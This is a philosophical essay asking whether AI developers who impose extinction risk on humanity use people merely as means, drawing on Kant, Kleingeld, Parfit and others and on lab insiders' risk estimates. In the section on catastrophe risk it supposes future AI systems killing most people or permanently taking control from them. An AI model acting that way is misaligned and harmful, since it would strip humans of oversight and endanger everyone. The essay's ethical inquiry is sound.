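# Does Exposing Humanity to AI Catastrophe Treat People Merely as Means? Kantian Tests of Use and Consent

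## Kant's formula of humanity and the risk to be judged

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. People have relied on this idea in struggles against slavery and in the codes that govern medical research on human subjects. It bears on artificial intelligence because a few companies are building AI systems that some of their own senior staff think might kill everyone, and nobody has asked all the people at risk for their consent. Whether those companies treat the rest of humanity merely as means depends on what Kant meant, which scholars dispute, and on what the companies are doing and why.

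In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant set out the principle that scholars call the formula of humanity. In the translation the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld gives in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, it commands each of us to act so as to "use the humanity, whether in your own person" or in anyone else's, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

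Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends (goals) independently of one's inclinations, not the human species or kindness. He thinks this capacity distinguishes human beings from other animals. Using the capacity always involves using the person who has it, so Kant uses "the humanity in a person" and "a person" interchangeably. Kleingeld compares this to running one program on a computer, which is also using the computer.

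An end in the everyday sense is something an agent wants to bring about, such as a house or a cure. A person is an end in another sense. The person already exists, and has a worth that does not depend on being wanted or useful. Kant calls such a being an end in itself and says it has dignity, whereas things that an equivalent can replace have only a price. In practice, an end in itself limits what others may do to get what they want.

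Kant often allows people to use one another, but he strictly forbids using anyone merely as a means. In his own example of acceptable use, a client uses a mason to get a house, and the mason uses the client to earn money. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a surgeon who could save five patients by taking the vital organs of one unwilling "donor". Kantians condemn the operation even though more people would live. The prohibition is also only part of Kant's ethics. Someone who shows contempt for another person can wrong that person without using them at all, so other Kantian complaints against AI developers would remain even if the developers used nobody.

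Kant judges conduct by its maxim, the principle on which an agent acts, which states what the agent does and for what purpose. A shopkeeper who gives correct change to keep customers coming back acts on a different maxim from one who does so because cheating is wrong. Judging an AI developer's conduct therefore includes judging the developer's purpose.

### The false promise

Kant says little about what "merely" means, and much of the later debate goes back to one example in the *Groundwork*. A person who needs money adopts the maxim of borrowing it and promising to pay it back, knowing they never will.

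The lender believes the promise and hands over the money, but has agreed only to a loan, and the borrower is taking the money for good. Kant concludes that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him". Seeing through the trick would not make consent possible. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher whose analysis Kleingeld sets out, points out that a lender who knows the promise is false can no longer accept it as a promise, and can at most pretend to. The lender could still give the money as a gift, but that would be a different transaction from the one the borrower set up.

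Kant further concludes that because the lender cannot agree to the treatment, the lender also cannot "contain the end of this action", that is, share the borrower's goal. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that goal is presumably to get the money without ever paying it back. The borrower's ultimate purpose may be one the lender would gladly support, such as a cure for cancer, but the borrower has still lied and, on Kant's account, still uses the lender merely as a means. So a good final purpose does not by itself answer the charge, which is awkward for AI developers, since cures are among the first benefits they mention.

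The passage suggests two different explanations of what is wrong with the borrower's action. One is that the lender does not actually agree to it, because the lender does not share the borrower's end. The other is that the lender could not possibly agree. Kleingeld asks whether the problem is that the lender has not consented, that the lender could not rationally consent, or that the deception removed any chance to consent or refuse. Kleingeld also asks whether the consent should be to the action, to the maxim, or to the borrower's particular use of the lender.

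The answers hardly matter for the false promise, because it is wrong in all of these respects. But suppose a company announces openly that its next AI system has some chance of killing everyone, and then builds it. The company has deceived nobody about the danger, but nobody has agreed to it, and whether people would have reason to agree depends on what they stand to gain. In this case the clues support different conclusions, and the rival accounts of use and mere use arise from that conflict.

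### Who builds frontier AI, and what they say about the danger

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI systems. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI wants to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. According to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, it has reaffirmed that this must benefit all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people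 its conduct materially affects. This balancing would concern a Kantian, because Kant does not let anyone weigh the prohibition on mere use against other interests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a benevolent and a strategic reason for building AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that a company that declined to build it would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei also concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race that makes the risks worse, and calls for slowing the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) agrees about the incentives and adds that Anthropic is winning the race, which Karpf describes as one for market share and investors' cash.

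Part of that race is towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds the next generation of AI with little human help. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without this. OpenAI is pursuing it too, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company acknowledges it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

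On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

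According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also stressed that current models pose a low risk, and that the worry is about the superintelligence that self-improvement could produce. So the conduct to judge is mostly the building of future systems.

The concern extends beyond Anthropic. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls spending a night in 2023 absorbing the thought that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive in their lifetime. Pachocki also writes, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

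Other well-known estimates fall in a similar range, though they do not all cover the same outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on the technology, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's figure is 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports his figure as a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity. None of these numbers is measured. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened. Here, "catastrophe risk" means the chance that an AI system kills all or most people or permanently takes control from them.

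### Doubts about the danger

Many people think these warnings are overblown, and some call them marketing, arguing that a company raises its valuation by calling its product powerful enough to end the world, and may invite regulation that suits large incumbents. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares when Hubinger posted. There is some evidence against this charge. Coxon left two months before any of the equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, was calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Anthropic does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, where hype would be most profitable, but Mowshowitz finds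 the mention brief and the danger underplayed. Even so, people who are sincerely frightened can be wrong about the danger.

The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a more interesting, technical objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, arguing that the fear is about one narrow kind of system. Current AI agents are ordinary programs that repeatedly get a next step from a language model and carry it out. Millions of programmers use them without alarming results, and Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incident. The danger arises when a company gives agents hacking tools, removes the safeguards and lets them run unsupervised for days. Newport doubts that such agents can, on their own, become superintelligent or threaten human existence, though they could do a great deal of harm. He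 thinks the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue.

That is a fair account of the agents of September 2026, but it is less reassuring about their successors. According to figures OpenAI published that month and Kahn reported, its research staff were already using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two sides disagree about what such a system could build, and Kantian ethics cannot settle that question.

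The moral question is therefore whether imposing the risk, if it is more than negligible, uses people merely as means. A reader can reject every figure above and still ask this, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million deaths on average. Kant also looks at the maxim, the principle on which a person acts. Even if the danger is imaginary, a developer who believed in a 10% chance of catastrophe and went ahead was willing to take that chance with other people's lives.

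### The standard case

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm that they have not chosen. Everyone does this. Driving to work imposes a small risk on pedestrians, and a moral theory that forbade this would forbid almost everything. The AI case differs in how bad the harm would be, how many people are exposed to it and how little they can do to avoid it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, though passengers could at least decline to board those aircraft.

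It helps to have one fixed example. In the standard case, a developer trains a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The developer knows the figure and does not ask the people at risk. It does not want anyone to die, and the deaths would do nothing for its plans. There are three versions, which differ only in the maxim:

- Profit: "I will train this system, at a one-in-twenty risk to everyone's life, to earn more money."
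- Strategic lead: "I will train this system, at the same risk, so that my country or company stays ahead of its rivals."
- Benevolence: "I will train this system, at the same risk, to cure diseases and make people better off."

In the benevolent version, the people at risk are also the people the developer hopes to help. The chance of death is the same in all three versions, so if one passes a test and another fails, the difference must come from the developer's purpose. Real developers have a mix of these motives, as Anthropic's documents show.

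The 5% figure is only illustrative, and it is lower than Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates. A different number could change the outcome of weighing the danger against the benefits, but it would not change whether the people exposed were asked for their consent. The case also leaves out that a real developer does not know how large a risk it is creating, and that several companies create the danger together, so each can say the others would build the system anyway.

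A developer might also object that the maxims should not mention the risk, because the deaths would be a side effect that it foresees but does not need or intend. This objection is serious because Kant's prohibition covers people whom an agent uses, and it is not obvious that someone who might die by accident is being used for anything.

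## Whether people put at risk as a side effect are being used

The developer's defence is that it cannot be using people merely as a means if it is not using them at all. Using someone as a means involves giving them some part in one's plan, and a farmer in Malawi who has never touched a computer has no part in an AI company's plan. If the farmer had never been born, the company would train the same system on the same schedule and hope for the same revenue. So the company does not use the farmer, merely as a means or otherwise, however great the danger. The same may be true of billions of others.

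Anyone who thinks the company still wrongs the farmer in a way Kant would recognise can either widen the idea of use to cover the farmer or base the complaint on something other than use.

### What it takes to use someone

The first step is to ask whether a person is being used at all. Kleingeld calls this step trivial but thinks people sometimes overlook it. Kleingeld's account of mere use also has a condition about consent, but it matters only if the person is being used. On this account, an agent uses another person if and only if, in the agent's own reasoning, that person serves to bring about or further the agent's ends. Someone can therefore contribute to what another person wants without being used. If I buy food for a sleeping friend who wants some, I serve the friend's end, but the friend has not used me, because the friend has not done anything.

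In Kleingeld's clearest example, a woman at a music festival after dark wants to rest without sitting in the mud, so she sits on what she takes to be a large bag. It is in fact a man who has drunk himself into a coma. In Kant's sense she is not using the man, because in her own reasoning she is using a bag, though an onlooker might say she is using him as a seat. Kleingeld takes this focus on the agent's own reasoning from Kant, who addresses the agent directly and describes wrongdoers by what they will and have in mind.

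A second case concerns a jogger who has collapsed in a park and is not breathing. She cannot consent to resuscitation, so some critics have inferred that if Kant requires actual consent, a rescuer would be treating her merely as a means, which would be absurd. Kleingeld replies that the rescuer's end is to save her life and the means is the resuscitation, so the jogger herself is not a means to anything. Kleingeld attributes the confusion to two influential translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, who wrote "treat" where Kant wrote "use". A rescuer who roamed parks looking for people to revive in order to become famous would be using the jogger, even though the two rescues would look the same to an onlooker.

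In the profit version of the standard case, the company reasons that training will produce a powerful system and that the system will make money. The farmer figures in this reasoning, if at all, as someone who might die. Unlike the woman at the festival, the company knows that the farmer is there. But knowing that the farmer is in danger does not give the farmer a role in achieving the company's goal, so on Kleingeld's account the company does not use the farmer.

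Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks this account of use is too narrow. A thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car need not think about the owner, yet Kant lists assaults on people's property among his examples of using others merely as means. Fahmy also finds it hard to see why the rescuer is not using the jogger, whose presence is plainly necessary for saving her life. Fahmy prefers Samuel Kerstein's definition, on which an agent uses another by intentionally doing something to or with some aspect of them for the sake of an end, while intending that aspect's presence or participation to contribute to the end. Fahmy reads this as covering both the theft and the rescue.

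It still does not cover the farmer, because the company does something that may kill him or her but does not intend the farmer's presence or participation to contribute to anything. So this dispute does not defeat the developer's defence.

### Killing as a means and killing as a side effect

Derek Parfit gives three cases that separate the ways in which a death can be connected to someone's plan. In each, five people will die unless we act, and if we save them one other person, White, will die. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, describes them as follows:

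- Lifeboat: White is stranded on one rock and the five on another, and the tide is rising. We have one boat and time to reach only one of the rocks.
- Tunnel: A runaway train is heading for a tunnel where it would kill the five. We can switch it into another tunnel, but White is in that one.
- Bridge: The train is heading for the five and there is no other tunnel. White is standing on a trap-door in a bridge above the track. If we open it by remote control, White will fall in front of the train and trigger its automatic brake.

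In Lifeboat we fail to save White. In Tunnel we kill White as a side effect of saving the five, and in Bridge we kill White as the means of saving them. Nearly everyone who considers the cases thinks we may save the five in Lifeboat, and most think so about Tunnel, but most think it would be wrong in Bridge. (Parfit himself argues that White could rationally consent in all three.)

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work made such cases famous, suggested that we use the one person only if we could not have saved the five had that person gone out of existence just before we started. If White had vanished from the second tunnel, switching the train would still have saved the five, and without harming anyone, whereas we could not have saved them if White had vanished from the bridge. By this test, the farmer is clearly not being used, and neither is White in Tunnel.

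Thomson's Loop is also the hardest case for anyone who relies on the distinction. The side track rejoins the main line, so the train would still reach the five if the body of one heavy man did not stop it. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, argues that whether the person at the switch uses the man depends on how that person reasons. Kleingeld imagines two bystanders, Tili and Manuela. Tili turns the train towards the man so that his body will stop it, and would push him off a bridge for the same purpose. Manuela will save the greater number only if she can do so without using anyone who has not agreed. She turns the train because she sees that one person will die if she does and five will die if she does not. Kleingeld holds that Tili uses the man and Manuela does not, though both turn the train.

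I find Manuela's reasoning less innocent than Kleingeld does, because the five survive only if the man's body stops the train, and she must be counting on that. Some plans for AI resemble Loop. Suppose a company releases a system with known weaknesses because it expects hospitals, banks and governments to find the faults and repair the damage before it spreads. The company is then relying on the people who do that work, so they are not bystanders in the way the farmer is.

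The standard case is closer to Tunnel, but it is worse for the developer in at least two ways. In Tunnel the train is already moving, and switching it reduces the number of deaths. The developer starts the train, and in the profit version there is no larger group to save. Dario Amodei argues that authoritarian powers will build the technology if responsible companies do not, which in effect means that the train is already moving. If he is right, the strategic version is much more like Tunnel, but only for a developer whose lead actually lowers the danger.

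Kleingeld also warns that turning the train may be wrong for some other reason, even if the person at the switch does not use White merely as a means. Overlooking this possibility would work in developers' favor.

### What it would be to intend a risk

The distinction between Tunnel and Bridge is central to the doctrine of double effect, a principle often traced to Thomas Aquinas. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Someone who bombs an arms factory, foreseeing that some people nearby will die, may satisfy these conditions, but someone who bombs the same people to terrify their government does not.

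*Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (Hughes 2019) argues that the doctrine of double effect expresses the formula of humanity and covers risk as well as harm. A Kantian might connect the doctrine to the formula because the terror bomber's plan works through what happens to the victims, so they have a role in it, while the factory bomber's plan would work just as well if the victims were all away.

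Extending the doctrine to risk matters here because the developer does not intend anyone's death and, at a 5% risk, does not expect it either. The doctrine would hardly apply to developers if it covered only harm. Including risk lets us ask whether the developer intends the *risk*, which a person can do without wanting the harm. For example, a promoter who sells tickets to watch a man walk a high wire without a net does not want him to fall, but needs him to be in danger because the danger draws the crowd. Similarly, a government that dreads nuclear war might still intend the risk of it during a crisis, deliberately letting events slip a little out of its control in the hope that the growing chance of an accidental war will make its rival back down.

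A rough test of whether people put at risk are being used is to imagine the risk gone, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether whoever imposed it loses anything. The promoter loses the audience and the government loses its leverage, but a driver who speeds to get to work on time loses nothing. In all three versions of the standard case, the developer is like the driver and would be glad to learn that the chance of catastrophe was zero.

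Some AI projects, however, would use the people they put at risk. If a state built a system it could not fully control so that its rivals would be afraid to provoke it, it would intend the risk to everyone. It would be using the farmer in Malawi to deter those rivals, roughly as a kidnapper uses a hostage. A developer that released a system to see what went wrong might also need people to be exposed, since their exposure would produce the information. A company that emphasizes the danger to impress investors is a less clear case, because it needs people to believe in the danger but would do no worse if that belief were false.

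Cutting corners on safety is the awkward case. Suppose a company skips six months of safety testing to stay ahead of a competitor. Its lead comes from the time it saves, not from endangering people, since it would save the same time if the tests turned out to have been unnecessary. Similarly, a developer that wants a system able to outwit any human being intends the ability that makes the system dangerous, but not the danger, since the ability might in principle come without it. Philosophers have long complained that this reasoning excuses people too easily. It would let a man who dynamites someone stuck in the mouth of a cave claim that he intended only to clear the entrance. I think the complaint is fair in the cave case, where blowing the victim up and killing him are practically the same event. It is weaker for AI, where the system might well be built without anybody dying.

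Even so, the doctrine does not always excuse the developer, because the good effect has to justify the bad one. A one-in-twenty chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 400 million deaths. No company's earnings could justify that, so the profit version fails even if nobody intends the risk. The strategic and benevolent versions depend on how much good the developer could really do.

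### People the developer needs and people it does not

The argument so far has been about the farmer, but many people do have a part in AI developers' plans. Engineers build the systems. Contract workers rate the answers, and customers pay for them and often provide conversations that show developers what to fix. An enormous number of people wrote the books, articles and forum posts that developers train their models on. Developers need something from all of these people and so can use them, well or badly.

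The farmer may have contributed nothing. The same may be true of newborn babies, people who have never been online, and future generations, who will never exist if everyone dies. These people matter to the defence because any complaint that depends on having contributed does not apply to them.

Suppose that a company trains its AI system on a novelist's books without asking, and that the system could kill everyone. There seems to me to be a strong reason to say that the company uses the novelist's work and, separately, endangers the novelist. If the system kills everyone, the novelist will die for the same reason as a neighbour who has never written anything, and withdrawing every book would not change the danger to the novelist.

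The danger may still matter to whether some people are being used. On Kleingeld's account, people who agree to serve someone's purpose need to know what the purpose is and what it will require of them. A novelist who agreed to help build a writing aid has not agreed to help build something that might kill everyone. Kerstein has examined a similar problem in medical research that uses biological specimens donated for other purposes. *How to Treat Persons*, a review of Kerstein's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his treatment of it as convincing. A donor whose cells ended up in a weapons programme could complain about how the programme had used them, even if the weapon was never fired. Similarly, the danger is relevant to the novelist's complaint because the company should have disclosed it before asking for help.

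But that complaint is about the use of the books. It would be just as sound if the system turned out to be perfectly safe, and the neighbour has no such complaint. It therefore does not seem to explain what is wrong with risking both their lives.

On Kleingeld's definition, training on someone's writing may not even use the *writer*, because the company may be thinking only about the text, as the thief thinks only about the bag. Fahmy would count the theft as a use of the owner, and so perhaps the training as a use of the writer, but not every use without permission is wrong. Fahmy borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which someone looks out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. The observer uses the passers-by to decide what to wear without asking them, but it is implausible that this wrongs them. Whether training on public writing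 is more like looking at coats or taking a bag depends on what rights writers have over their work, which has little to do with extinction.

Exposure to danger comes closest to being part of how people are used when a company pays them to handle dangerous systems, for example by trying to provoke a model into doing harm. Facing the danger is part of the job, but few people do this work, and those who do accepted the job.

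### Treating people as ends without using them

Even if developers do not use bystanders, Kant's formula also requires them always to treat humanity as an end. Kleingeld imagines a drowning swimmer who cries out to someone who could easily help but has a policy of never helping anyone. That person does not use the swimmer, but still breaches the formula. Kant says much the same about a man who refuses to help others in need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Kantians think it is far more important to understand this half of the formula than the ban on mere use.

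On what Fahmy calls the duty-based account, we use someone merely as a means if and only if we use them as a means and, in doing so, violate a duty we owe them. Some of these duties are consent-sensitive, meaning that the other person can release us from them, as when a car's owner lets a friend take it. Others are consent-insensitive. Fahmy argues that the duty not to kill people for our own optional purposes is usually one of these, because killing a person destroys the capacity for morality that gives them dignity. So people may not kill themselves for such purposes, and they cannot authorise anyone else to kill them either.

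The duty-based account still counts people as merely used only if they are used in some way, so the ban on mere use does not cover the farmer. But the duties come from the command to treat people as ends, and developers owe the farmer that treatment as much as they owe it to anyone. Mere use is then only one way of failing to treat a person as an end, and Fahmy mentions indifference as another. Fahmy's argument about killing concerns killing someone as a means, so to condemn the developer, a Kantian would have to extend it to killing as a side effect and then to a 5% chance of killing.

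In *Poverty, Exploitation, Mere Things and Mere Means*, Martin Sticker (2021) calls this indifference treating people as "mere things". We do this when we mistreat people because they have no instrumental value to us, and Sticker argues that Kant's formula forbids it too. His main concern is the world's poorest people, whom the rich more often ignore than exploit. "Mere thing" describes the farmer's position better than "mere means" does. The draft paper *Blind Spots* adds the case of treating someone as an obstacle, to be removed because they are in the way. Most people whom AI development endangers are not obstacles to it, though those who campaign to stop it might be.

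Some developers could be indifferent to whether people survive. A company that knew of a cheap precaution and didn't bother to take it would be treating everyone's survival as irrelevant, and I can't see how that could be compatible with treating people as ends. The real companies are harder to accuse of indifference. Anthropic pays Evan Hubinger and others to work on preventing the catastrophe they fear, and Amodei has called for a slower pace. Complacency, which Sticker's category also includes, is a more plausible charge, because people can care whether others live and still give those lives too little weight against a product launch.

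Allen Wood, a leading interpreter of Kant, reads the formula as requiring our actions to express proper respect for the worth of humanity, whatever we happen to feel. So sincere anguish about the danger would not excuse a developer who acted recklessly. To the complaint that the formula is too vague to yield definite conclusions, Wood answers that its central concepts are reasonably clear. Parfit is not persuaded, because even with clear concepts it can be far from clear what counts as respecting humanity. Kant and some Stoics both appealed to dignity, but Kant thought that ending one's life to escape suffering was disrespectful to humanity, while those Stoics thought it dignified to choose when to die. For the standard case, I think Wood and Parfit are each partly right. Gambling with everyone's life for money is disrespectful on any reading I can think of, but people who agree about the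 worth of humanity could easily disagree about a gamble meant to cure cancer.

Formosa's *Dignity and Respect* divides the formula into two principles. One yields our perfect duties, including the duty not to destroy or damage people's rational capacities unjustifiably. The other yields imperfect duties to help people develop and exercise those capacities. On this account, rational capacities have a worth beyond comparison with that of any optional goal, so it is irrational to destroy them for one. This counts heavily against the profit version, since money is an optional goal. The benevolent version is more difficult, because the patients the developer hopes to save have the same dignity as the people it endangers. Formosa allows a soldier to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades for the same reason, though the soldier gives up only his own life.

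Risk is also a problem for Formosa's principle. If nothing optional could justify endangering a rational being, it would be wrong to drive to a restaurant. "Unjustifiably" therefore has to be read in a way that allows the drive but rules out the gamble, and the principle alone does not specify which risks are justified.

Formosa derives all perfect duties from the ban on mere use. So if recklessly killing a stranger breaches a perfect duty, the killer has treated the stranger as a mere means, even if the stranger was of no use to anyone. That would save the original charge against developers, but only by applying "means" to people who are not means to anything, which Kleingeld objects to in the drowning case. It seems better to accept that reckless killing breaches a perfect duty without calling it mere use.

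But the duty cannot be merely an imperfect one, which leaves people some freedom about when and how much to help. If that were all the developer owed, the farmer's complaint would be like a stranger's complaint that a rich man has not given him money. The cases differ because the developer would be creating the danger, while the rich man did not make the stranger poor.

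## What "merely" rules out, and whether a benevolent mission escapes it

AI developers certainly use some people, such as their engineers and customers. Even if they also use everyone they put at risk, that alone would not make their conduct wrong, since a client uses a mason without using the mason *merely* as a means. A developer with a benevolent mission could say that it doesn't use people merely as means either, because it risks their lives for their own benefit and would never sacrifice them for its convenience. Whether this is a good defence depends on what "merely" rules out. It might rule out a callous attitude, or it might rule out going ahead without people's agreement, however much the developer cares about them.

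### Parfit: a concern that limits what we would do

Parfit takes "merely" almost literally, so that we treat people merely as a means when we regard them as tools that we may use in whatever way works best. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One chooses the methods that produce the best data, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but only the first uses them merely as a means, because concern for the animals limits what the second will do to them.

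The same goes for people. We do not treat someone merely as a means if a moral belief significantly limits what we would do to them, or if we choose to bear some burden for their sake. The belief need not be true. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat carrying Parfit's mother on a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her keep either her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit says they did not treat her merely as a means, even if the robbery was wrong.

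This test depends on what an agent would have done if the facts had been different. If the first scientist happens to run a painless experiment, she still treats her animals merely as a means, because she would have hurt them had it been slightly more convenient. Likewise, an agent's concern can be real even if she never has to act on it. In a case Parfit calls Accident, a malfunctioning machine will kill you unless you injure a bystander, Blue. Destroying one of Blue's fingers would save your life but leave you completely paralysed, and destroying a second would leave you unharmed. You believe that only saving a life could justify such an injury, so you destroy one finger and accept the paralysis.

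You have harmed Blue without her consent to save yourself, and on Robert Nozick's view that is enough to count as treating her merely as a means. Parfit answers that if you had regarded Blue as a mere means, you would have taken both fingers. He then supposes that the threat of paralysis disappears before you act, so you lose nothing by stopping at one finger. He argues that this change cannot mean you are treating Blue merely as a means, since you would have accepted paralysis to spare her second finger if the threat had remained.

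### Why Parfit judges acts by the harm they do

If mere use is a matter of attitude, people can treat others merely as means without acting wrongly. Parfit imagines a gangster who would injure almost anyone if it benefited him. He pays for a cup of coffee only because robbing the seller is not worth the trouble. He regards the seller much as he would a vending machine, but he does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee.

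Narrowing the principle to condemn mere use only when it harms someone without their consent still leaves it too strict. Parfit supposes that the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg, causing mild and brief pain. The gangster regards the stranger as a mere tool too, so even the narrower principle would forbid him to save the child. That is clearly wrong, because a kinder parent could do the same thing with a clear conscience.

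Parfit concludes that the ban on mere use should apply only to attitudes. For acts, he proposes a Harm Principle, under which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless the act is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not disproportionate to that aim. In his example, a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people, and the only way to prevent this is to kill one innocent person, Green, who is safe underground. He thinks most of us would accept that killing Green is permissible.

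This account of mere use seems to miss the case Kant started from, a borrower who makes a false promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a borrower might still refuse to murder the lender's family, and might not lie at all if the loss would bankrupt the lender. He does not regard the lender as a mere tool, but Kant says that he uses the lender merely as a means. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Parfit also discusses a stronger principle, on which it is wrong even to come close to treating someone merely as a means. That principle might rule out the borrower's conduct, but it leaves open how much concern is enough.

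### Kleingeld: use only on condition of consent

On Kleingeld's account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent uses that person without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the person's genuine and informed actual consent. Kleingeld does not try to measure the agent's concern.

An agent who gets a person's consent still uses that person merely as a means if she would have gone ahead without it. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects members of an ethnic group to dangerous medical experiments that promise to benefit the rest of humanity. One victim, a radical utilitarian, sincerely consents because he thinks the benefits to others far outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs when she hears of it. She uses him merely as a means, like the others, because his consent makes no difference to what she does.

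Claudia Blöser, one of Kleingeld's critics, suggested the case of a dictator who takes only volunteers, apparently to avoid resistance. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replies that this dictator fails too, because she asks for consent as a convenience and not on principle. An AI company that sought the public's agreement only to avoid lawsuits would have the same problem.

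The consenting victim has real counterparts in people who welcome the danger of AI. When asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humanity were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." If a developer would carry on whether or not people like Sutton agreed, their agreement does not change how it treats them, let alone how it treats everyone else.

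Using people for a good purpose can still be using them merely as means. Kleingeld says that Kant's formula does not permit tricking an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if the egoist ought to contribute. A slave master who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day gives them something they want, but still uses them merely as means, because the decision is entirely his. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld traces this to Kant's idea of freedom as independence from another person's arbitrary choice, which means that someone who depends on a kind master is still not free.

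Kleingeld also has an answer to cases like the gangster's. The man who revives joggers to become famous uses them merely as a means, and his maxim is impermissible, but reviving them is still the right thing to do. She holds that the ban forbids an outward act only when nobody could perform it without using someone merely as a means, as with taking organs from an unsuspecting healthy person. So the ban can condemn acts as well as attitudes, contrary to Parfit's conclusion.

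Her account may still count too many acts as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who positions herself so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses that person without consent but hardly wrongs them. It also describes a doctor who enrols an unconscious patient in a study because only an experimental treatment could save the patient's life. Kleingeld replies that the doctor may presume consent to the treatment, since people who collapse generally want to go on living. A developer could hardly give the same reply, because people's wish to live counts against presuming that they accept a 5% chance of death and, unlike the patient, most of them could be asked.

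### Ranking goals above people, and weighing the ban

Nelson (2018), in *On the Practical Irrational of Immorality*, argues that a lack of possible rational consent is only a symptom of what is wrong with using someone merely as a means. On his Evaluativist account, which draws on Kant's distinction between price and dignity, we do this when our action, fully thought through, would commit us to valuing some goal of our own above that person's humanity. If I get my neighbour to mend my roof by falsely promising to fix his cars, I value the repair above his capacity to decide what he will take part in. Nelson argues that this is also irrational, because my goals are worth something only if the capacity to choose goals is. It is like giving up happiness for money when money is useful only for being happy.

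Nelson does not share Parfit's intuitions about the scientists or the bandits. He thinks both scientists use their animals as mere means, though he gives the second some credit for caring about their pain. He also thinks the bandits are much better than bandits who take everything, but he sees no reason to acquit them of treating their victims as mere means.

One of Nelson's examples is closer to the benevolent developer. Jill does not tell John about a job offer because she rightly thinks he would take the job and be miserable in it. She does him no harm and may even help him, but Nelson says she treats him as a mere means because she acts as though his will need not be involved in a decision that is his to make. A developer that decides for everyone that the hope of cures is worth a one-in-twenty chance of death looks a lot like Jill, although its decision might also kill them. The comparison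 is imperfect because the job offer is plainly John's business, whereas no single person has the sole right to decide about a danger to everyone.

Samuel Kerstein, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that using people merely as a means is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but other reasons may outweigh that reason. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this view attractive. Suppose we could save a million people from a nuclear conflagration by using one person, who has no chance to refuse. Many people would think this permissible, even if we used that person merely as a means.

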